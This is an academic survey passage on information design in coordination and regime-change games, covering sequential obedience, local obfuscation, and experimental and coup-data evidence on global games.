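Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, found the general condition behind the limit of one half. Their theorem covers any finite number of players and states, if each player has two actions and investing never becomes less attractive as more of the others invest. It also requires a state in which investing is dominant for everyone, like the good state in the example.

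An outcome specifies how likely each combination of a state and actions is. To test whether an outcome can survive adversarial selection, imagine that the designer approaches the players who are going to invest one at a time, in an order γ that may be random and may depend on the state θ. Let ν(γ, θ) be the probability of that order and state. Let dᵢ(γ, θ) be player i's gain from investing instead of staying out when only the players before i in the order invest. The outcome satisfies sequential obedience if there is a way to choose the orders such that, for every player i who ever invests,

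Σ ν(γ, θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0

where the sum runs over all states and all orders that include i. Each player must be willing to invest without knowing their place in the order, while expecting only those ahead of them to invest. The order exists only in the designer's calculation, since the players receive their messages and act simultaneously.

In the two-investor example, suppose each investor is equally likely to come first. In the good state, each gains 1 by investing. In the bad state, the investor who comes first loses 3 and the other gains 1, an average of −1. The condition is therefore 0.25 − b > 0, which gives the same limit as before.

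The theorem has two parts:

- If some message scheme produces an outcome in its worst equilibrium, the outcome satisfies sequential obedience and ordinary obedience, meaning that each player wants to follow the plan when everyone else does. It must also give each state its true probability.
- If an outcome meets these conditions, and everybody invests together with some positive probability in the state where investing is dominant, then a scheme exists that produces it in the worst equilibrium.

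The proof of necessity generalizes the argument about the two investors. Everybody initially plans to stay out, and players then switch to investing one by one whenever switching is strictly profitable. This produces an order of switching for each set of messages. Each switch is profitable when only earlier switchers invest, so switching is also profitable on average over all the messages on which a player switches. That average is the sum in the definition.

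To show that the condition is sufficient, Morris and colleagues build a scheme that works in every such game. The designer draws an order that satisfies the condition and, separately, a starting number from a long and nearly flat distribution. The first player in the order receives the next number, the second receives the one after that, and so on. Players meant to stay out get a separate message. Occasionally, when investing is dominant, she instead sends everyone the same very low number. Players who see the lowest numbers are therefore almost certain that investing is dominant, and they invest.

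A player with a higher number can infer almost nothing about their place in the order, because the starting number could have been almost anything. If everyone with a lower number invests, this player's expected gain is close to the sum in the definition, divided by the probability that the player appears in the order. The sum is positive, so the player invests, and the same reasoning applies to the next number. Players in the basic global game cannot infer their rank from their signal for a similar reason, although the noise in that game is the modeller's assumption rather than a designer's choice.

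For a given game, the conditions are a finite list of linear inequalities, so one can search for the best outcome by linear programming. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) applies this method to agents who cooperate only if it is worthwhile under the most cautious belief about how many others will cooperate.

Hoshino (2022), in *Multi-Agent Persuasion*, shows that the designer can make her preferred action profile the only rationalizable outcome if it satisfies a generalized form of risk dominance. This holds however unlikely the favourable states are, provided they are possible. In the example, investing in the bad state does not satisfy this condition, because a lone investor loses 3 and a successful pair gains only 1 each. If a lone investor lost only 0.5, each pair of messages could be almost twice as likely as the one before, instead of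 a third as likely. Nine pairs of messages would then be enough to make both players always invest, even if the good state had a probability of one in a thousand.

### When everyone should act alike

In the two-investor example, the best scheme never leads one investor to invest alone. Morris and colleagues prove that this holds more widely in potential games, where one function, the potential, describes every player's incentives. If the potential is set to zero when everybody stays out, its value in the example is 2 when both invest in the good state, −2 when both invest in the bad state, and −3 when only one invests in the bad state.

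Their main condition is that when only some players invest, the potential is at most their share of the players times the potential when everybody invests. It holds here because −3 is below half of −2. The designer's own payoff must have the same property, at least wherever the potential is higher with some players investing than with all of them. Under these conditions, she can do no better than to make everybody invest or everybody stay out. She makes everybody invest in all the states where the potential of joint investment is positive, then adds other states until the average potential falls to zero, starting with those where the potential falls least for each unit of benefit to her.

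The conclusion is unsurprising when the players are identical, but it can also hold when they differ. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, investing costs one player 7 and the other 8, and each gains 3 if both invest. The state is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good state adds 9 to the return from investing. A designer who could choose the equilibrium would have the first player always invest and the second invest 90 percent of the time. Under adversarial selection, she does best by having both invest together, up to 75 percent of the time. The difference in costs affects only the order, with the lower-cost player coming first twice as often.

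If the players differ too much, coordinating them is no longer optimal for the designer. In a variant of the two-investor example, investor 2 loses 10 in the bad state even when both invest, and 14 when investing alone. The designer can then get both to invest in the bad state with a probability of at most 0.025. At any higher probability, investor 2 would refuse even if investor 1 were certain to invest. But the designer can get investor 1 to invest alone in that state with a probability of up to 1/12, or about 0.083. If she wants to maximize the expected number of investors, getting investor 1 to invest alone is better.

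### Blurring the strength of a regime

In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, Fei Li, Yangbo Song and Mofei Zhao apply private messages to the regime-change game. The designer wants the regime to survive, so staying out replaces investing as the action she encourages. The players' only information is what she sends them.

Suppose c is 0.4 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.1. When θ is above 1, the regime survives any attack and the designer sends everyone message 1. When θ is a little below 1, she sends message 1 to a share 1 − θ of the players and message 2 to the rest. At θ = 0.8, 20 percent receive message 1. These players stay out if message 1 leaves at least a 60 percent chance that θ is above 1, because an attack then succeeds at most 40 percent of the time. The other 80 percent cannot bring down a regime of strength 0.8 on their own.

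Regimes in this range can now help protect weaker ones. When θ is lower still, the designer sends message 2 to a share 1 − θ of players and message 3 to the rest, and so on. Each player receives a message that matches either the regime's actual strength or a slightly greater one. Below some threshold θ*, the designer gives up and everyone attacks.

The threshold follows from a simple average. Counting every strength above 1 as 1, the regimes she saves must have an average strength of at least 1 − c:

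E[min(θ, 1) | θ > θ*] = 1 − c

In the basic global game with precise signals, a regime survives only if its own strength is above 1 − c, or 0.6. With private messages, only the average has to reach 0.6, so strong regimes can make up for weak ones, and θ* falls to about 0.11. With public messages, the designer needs a 60 percent chance that θ is above 1, which puts the threshold at about 0.93.

| Different messages available | Regimes survive above θ = |
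|---|---|
| 2, public | 0.93 |
| 2, private | 0.63 |
| 3, private | 0.27 |
| 4, private | 0.13 |
| 5 or more, private | 0.11 |

Li and colleagues interpret a limit on the number of messages as a limit on how many steps of the players' reasoning the designer can influence. In the example, most of the benefit comes from the first few steps, so the scheme doesn't depend on people following an endless chain of reasoning. But with a limited number of messages, the players no longer all act alike. If the designer has only two messages, 80 percent of players attack a regime of strength 0.8 and fail.

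With unlimited messages, other schemes reach the same threshold as local blurring. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that simple global-game signals can achieve the best outcome whenever there is a continuum of identical players. Local blurring is the only optimal scheme when messages are limited and the designer can't save every regime.

### Leaks, mistakes and outside information

These schemes work only if players keep their messages to themselves. If the two investors compared messages 3 and 2, both would learn that the state was bad, and they could again both stay out. Only the first pair, 1 and 2, would still lead to investment, so the probability would fall back to one third, the limit for public messages. Morris and colleagues prove that, in general, a designer who plans for the worst case of what players might share can do no better than a public message.

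Li and colleagues argue that local blurring is less vulnerable because only two messages circulate at any θ, so two players who compare messages will often have the same one. They also suggest sending the same message to everyone in a closed social group, though this would save fewer regimes. Their argument for local blurring is weaker if players ask more than one person. At θ = 0.5, someone who asked nine others would almost certainly see both messages and could work out the range that contains θ. If everyone did this, an attack on any regime with θ below 1 could succeed again.

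The designer also has to know the payoffs precisely, because the best schemes leave players almost indifferent. Suppose she uses the probabilities in the first table, but a lone investor actually loses 3.1. An investor with message 1 then stays out, so the chain never starts and neither invests, even in the good state. She can protect herself by planning for a larger loss. If a lone investor loses L, the highest probability of investment is

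0.25 × (L + 1)/(L − 1)

for L of at least 5/3, below which both can always be brought to invest. Planning for a loss of 4 lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.42, a modest price for insurance against a complete failure.

Outside information can also stop the chain. If it were common knowledge that both investors could see the state, message 1 would persuade nobody in the bad state, and in the worst equilibrium they would invest only in the good state. Li and colleagues explain that when players instead have normally distributed signals of their own, a high signal never rules out a weak regime, so each step of the chain protects fewer regimes. They doubt that any general conclusion is possible, because the best policy depends on the form of the private information.

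The theorem is also less complete for games with more than two actions. Morris and colleagues show that a version of sequential obedience is still necessary, but whether it is sufficient is known only in special cases.

### Keeping to the rule

In two thirds of bad cases in the two-investor example, the designer has to tell both investors to stay out. Once she knows the state is bad, she would rather send them encouraging numbers. But if they expected her to send messages 1 and 2 whatever the state, they would learn nothing from the messages, and in the worst equilibrium neither would ever invest.

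The temptation disappears if the scheme can save every regime. In the regime-change example with θ between 0 and 1.1, private messages can do this once the cost of attacking reaches about 0.45, compared with about 0.91 for public messages. Li and colleagues use this comparison to explain why many autocrats now rely less on violence and more on misinformation. Repression raises the cost of attacking, and a ruler who can send different messages to different citizens needs less of it. The explanation fits the broad trend, but the model assumes that citizens have no other sources of information. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the social media that are supposed to make the strategy possible.

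In Koh and colleagues' model, a designer who can keep releasing public information needs neither private messages nor a binding promise. They point out that with a single round of messages, even private ones, the designer can generally achieve more in her favourite equilibrium than she can guarantee. With the two investors, she can achieve one but guarantee only one half.

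## Evidence from laboratory experiments and from data on coups

Economists rarely know what speculators or creditors believed before a crisis, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets the fundamental and decides what each participant sees. In the attack experiments below, a weaker status quo brings a larger reward for a successful attack, so it is simpler to describe each situation by its reward than by θ. Participants attack when the reward, or their signal of it, is above some cutoff, so a lower cutoff means more attacks.

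### Public and private information

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups in which everyone knew the reward with groups in which each person had only a private signal of it. The experiment, which Heinemann describes in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, had 29 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 participants. A standard session had 16 rounds of ten decisions, each a choice between a safe payoff and an attack. The safe payoff was 20 in one half of the session and 50 in the other.

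The reward ranged from 10 to 90, and attackers received it only if enough of the group joined them. In most sessions, an attack needed eight attackers to succeed when the reward was 50, but only three when it was 70. Private signals were within 10 points of the true reward. After each round, participants learned the rewards and how many people had attacked.

In the most efficient equilibrium with public information, everyone attacks whenever the reward exceeds the safe payoff. The only equilibrium with private signals has a higher cutoff. The table shows average cutoffs in the 23 standard sessions.

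| Safe payoff (efficient cutoff) | Attackers needed at a reward of 50 | Prediction with private signals | Observed with private signals | Observed with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.7 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 |

(Heinemann's summary prints 54.0 instead of 57.0 in the last row, but his estimates for the individual sessions average 57.0.)

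Over 90 percent of participants used cutoffs, whether their information was public or private. Cutoffs rose with the safe payoff and with the number of attackers needed, as the theory predicts. But groups with public information always settled between the efficient cutoff and the global-game prediction, and most groups with private signals also attacked more than predicted. Two longer sessions of 40 rounds did not converge to the equilibrium either. Heinemann attributes this to participants earning more when they departed from it together.

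Public information lowered the cutoff by 3.6 points on average, but it didn't make behaviour less predictable. The unexplained variation in groups' cutoffs was about the same with public information (3.6 points) as with private signals (3.4 points). It should have been larger with public information if groups had picked freely among the many equilibria. An outsider who knew the reward could better predict whether an attack would succeed when participants knew it too, because noisy signals made individual choices more erratic.

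So a game can have many equilibria in theory while similar groups settle on similar ones in practice. But the order in which groups faced different payoffs had some influence. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that started with it had cutoffs about 5 points higher than groups that had first played with 50. This difference was larger than the one between public and private information. The experiment didn't include a noisy public signal alongside private ones, so it didn't test the theory's condition on their relative precision.

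### Buying precision

In *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, Szkup and Trevino let participants pay for better signals. Students at New York University played 50 rounds in fixed pairs. An attack cost 18, and the reward was normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 50. An attack always failed if the reward was below 0 and always succeeded if it was 100 or more. In between, it succeeded only if both players attacked.

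The efficient cutoff is therefore 18, and the risk-dominant one is twice that, 36.

Before each round, 84 of the working paper's 292 participants chose from six levels of noise. The theory predicts that both players buy a signal with a standard deviation of 10.

| Standard deviation of the signal | Price | Share of choices in the last 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 3.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 18.4% |
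| 10 (predicted) | 2 | 36.9% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 22.4% |

Participants chose the predicted signal most often, but 37 percent of choices were for a more precise signal and 26 percent for a less precise one. Most participants kept to their own choice of signal, so the differences between them persisted, whereas in Szkup and Trevino's theory identical players all buy the same precision.

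More surprisingly, pairs who bought precise signals attacked more often than pairs who bought noisy ones, whereas theory predicts the opposite. The average reward of 50 is well above the cost of 18, so players with noisy signals should rely on this favourable prior and attack often. More precise signals should make them more cautious and bring the cutoff closer to 36. When participants chose their actions directly, 62 percent of the situations that required coordination ended in a successful attack if both partners had bought high precision, compared with 15 percent if both had bought low precision. The high-precision figure comes from only 29 situations, about as many as two pairs would meet in 25 rounds.

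### The same precision without the purchase

People who pay for precise information may be more eager to attack. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, avoid this problem by assigning the precision of each participant's information. Their 202 participants played the same game, some with a known reward and the others with a signal of it whose standard deviation was 1, 10 or 20. In some sessions, participants also reported their beliefs about the reward and their partner's action. The table compares the average cutoffs with those of pairs who had bought similar precision.

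| Precision | Prediction | Bought | Assigned | Assigned, with questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34 to 35 | 25.3 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| Medium | 28 to 32 | 27.8 | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| Low | 19 to 23 | 50.7 | 36.2 | 39.9 |

With precise signals, cutoffs were well below the risk-dominant 36, whether or not participants had paid for the signals. When participants knew the reward exactly, 77 percent used the efficient cutoff of 18. Better information thus moved play towards the efficient outcome, whereas in theory play should approach the risk-dominant one.

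The pattern is less regular at lower precision. In the sessions without questions about beliefs, the cutoffs of participants assigned medium precision and those assigned low precision did not differ significantly. In the working paper, participants who bought medium precision behaved as predicted, but those assigned it used a much higher cutoff. In another version of that experiment, participants stated their cutoffs directly, and those who bought medium precision chose higher cutoffs than those who bought low precision. The evidence is therefore stronger for efficient play with precise signals than for a consistent relation between precision and cutoffs.

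### Optimism about the partner

Szkup and Trevino's explanation is that precise signals make people optimistic about their partner and noisy signals make them pessimistic. They call these biases sentiments. With a very precise signal, a player at the cutoff knows the reward almost exactly, so only the partner's action is in doubt. If the player thinks the partner will attack with probability p, the cutoff satisfies

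cutoff × p = 18

In the global game, p is one half and the cutoff is 36. In the extended model, a sentiment of size α raises p to Φ(α/√2), so greater optimism lowers the cutoff towards 18. The observed cutoff of 27.4 corresponds to a p of about 0.66, and the cutoff of 19.2 in the sessions with questions about beliefs corresponds to a p of about 0.94. Similarly, Heinemann found that the cutoffs in groups with public information fit a belief that each other person attacks with probability between 0.6 and 0.7.

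The reported beliefs support this explanation. Participants with precise signals estimated the reward accurately but thought their partners more likely to attack than equilibrium implies, while those with noisy signals thought their partners less likely to attack. In both cases, their beliefs were close to what their partners did, so they were "optimistic" only compared with the theory. The model assumes that sentiments depend on precision but does not explain why.

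Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient play with precise signals when they changed the pairs every round, which is evidence against the rival explanation that partners learned to cooperate over 50 rounds. Risk aversion doesn't fit well, because the same population would have to be risk-averse with noisy signals and strongly risk-seeking with precise ones. Participants who got precise signals for free also used low cutoffs, which can't be explained by a desire to recover the cost of precision, though that might have motivated those who paid.

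Limited reasoning is a more serious alternative explanation. In level-k models, the simplest players act at random, and each higher level best responds to the level below. Kneeland (2016) found that such a model fits Heinemann and colleagues' results better than equilibrium does. According to *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Helland and colleagues (2021) also found that it often explains behaviour in regime-change experiments better. Szkup and Trevino argue in response that it could fit their data only if the players assumed to act at random changed their behaviour with the precision of the signals.

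*Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, a later version of Szkup and Trevino's bought-precision study, adds an explanation based on which participants choose which precision. People who want to attack whenever it might be profitable have more use for good information, while less engaged players save their money. All the participants who bought high precision used cutoffs, but a quarter of those who bought low precision took the same action whatever their signal. Self-selection could explain why participants who bought noisy signals were more cautious than those assigned them. It can't be the whole explanation, since assigned precision also changed behaviour.

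### Too much weight on private information

*Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) studies a two-player game like Hellwig and Veldkamp's, in which each player tries to pick a number close to both an unknown state and the partner's number. Both see the same public signal and can buy a more precise private one. The public signal helps them predict each other, so they should give it more weight than they would if they only wanted to estimate the state.

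Let b be the weight a player would give the private signal when estimating the state alone, and α the importance of matching the partner. If both players are equally well informed, the equilibrium weight on the private signal is

β = (1 − α)b / (1 − αb)

If b and α are both one half, the weight falls from one half to one third.

Participants often bought more precision than the theory predicts, whether they played with a partner or alone. They also gave the private signal too much weight, but only when they had a partner. They still did so when the partner was a computer that followed the equilibrium strategy, so doubts about the partner's rationality can't be the main cause. The bias became much smaller when the experimenters told participants the best estimate of their partner's private signal, which suggests that people find it hard to work out what others know. Buying too much information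 reduced participants' earnings considerably more than overweighting the private signal, which had almost no effect on them.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on how people weigh public information. Szkup and Trevino cite Cornand and Heinemann (2014), who also found that participants gave it too little weight, and Dale and Morgan (2012), who found that participants gave too much weight to imprecise public signals. In *Clarity Trumps Content*, Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018) report that when matching others matters a lot, people choose a clearer source over a more informative one at the same price. This fits the idea that players want to know what others know, even if they don't make the best use of it.

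If speculators also underweight public signals, those signals would be less likely to create multiple equilibria than the theory implies. But the number-picking game has only one linear equilibrium, so these experiments don't directly test that implication.

### Estimating a global game from coups

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* applies the theory to the Cline Center's record of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. The data cover 10,764 country-years. Coup attempts occurred in 839 of them, and 376 succeeded.

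In the model, a coup attempt occurs whenever the benefit of a successful coup, b, is positive. Potential participants, who may be soldiers or civilians, then play the regime-change game with private signals. Joining a successful coup gives a payoff of b and joining a failed one gives a payoff of −1, which is equivalent to an attack cost c of 1/(1 + b).

The paper estimates the parameters by finding the values that make the observed record most likely. Economic growth, income and political institutions affect the benefit of a coup, while population growth and measures to protect the regime against coups affect the regime's strength. The precision of signals is harder to estimate because a record of successes and failures doesn't show how many people joined. The paper therefore treats coups classified as conspiratorial as attacks by less than 10 percent of potential participants, and popular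 ones as attacks by more than 90 percent.

| Size of the attack | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Strong | 11 | 71 |

If everyone knew the regime's strength almost exactly, nearly everyone would join coups that were going to succeed and almost nobody would join the others. Coups that fail with many participants or succeed with few are therefore evidence of noise in people's signals. The estimate of σ is 1.02 in the simplest version, where the standard deviation of regime strength is 1, so the noise in people's signals would be about as large as the variation in strength across regimes.

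With explanatory variables added, the paper gives a typical σ of 1.75. The coefficients of its preferred version imply lower values, around 1 in the mid-1980s and 1.4 by 2021. The estimates also depend on how one defines weak and strong attacks. Classifying coups by type is a rough substitute for counting participants. All 198 weak attempts failed, which suggests that some may have been plots that the authorities stopped before others could join.

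All the estimates are below √(2π), or about 2.51, the limit for a single equilibrium in this model. They don't show that real coups have only one equilibrium, because the estimation assumes this. If different countries had followed different equilibria, the estimation would attribute the resulting variation to noise or to unobserved differences between regimes. The set-identified methods that economists use for airline markets would avoid this assumption, though they might give much less precise estimates.

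The paper also simulates a one-standard-deviation increase in its index of information reliability. The number of successful coups changes by only 0.2 percent, but the number of large failures falls from three to about one. This resembles Liao and Szkup's theoretical result that better information improves individual decisions without changing which regimes fall. But it is weak evidence for that result, because there are only three large failures and the model assumes how information works.

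### If the information in a coup were endogenous

The estimates treat σ as a feature of the country and the year. If plotters can investigate before they act, σ also depends on what they stand to gain and on how close the regime is to falling. A reform that made coups less rewarding would then also change the precision of the plotters' information, and the paper's simulation of a more democratic world leaves out this effect.

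Public information could also restore multiple equilibria. An extra public signal would do so if its noise were below about 0.83 with σ at 1.02, or below about 1.5 with σ at 1.75. In Angeletos and Werning's talk-show example, where randomly chosen participants reveal their signals to everyone, two guests would be enough in either case. A market price would not necessarily have this effect. With γ = σ_ε = 1, as in the earlier examples, and σ at 1.02, the price noise would be 1.04, which is slightly too high.

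The paper treats each year as a separate game, so it leaves out what people learn when a regime survives an earlier coup. It also leaves out what they learn from the regime's defences. In the estimates, measures against coups are associated with weaker regimes, and the paper suggests that governments adopt them because they are already in danger. If potential plotters recognize this, they can learn about the regime's strength from a new defence, which also makes a coup harder.

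Nobody seems to have directly tested Angeletos and Pavan's policy game, in which attackers draw inferences from a defence of the status quo. The coup data record defences but not how people interpreted them. In an experiment, one participant could learn the strength of the status quo and choose whether to pay for a visible defence before the others decide whether to attack. The experimenter could repeat this in many groups, varying the noise in the attackers' signals, to check the predictions that hold in every equilibrium, such as that intervention becomes rarer as the signals become more precise. These predictions depend on attackers understanding that anyone who pays for the defence expects the status quo to survive. Participants in simpler games struggle to work out what one partner knows, so the experimenter should also ask the attackers what they infer from the defence.
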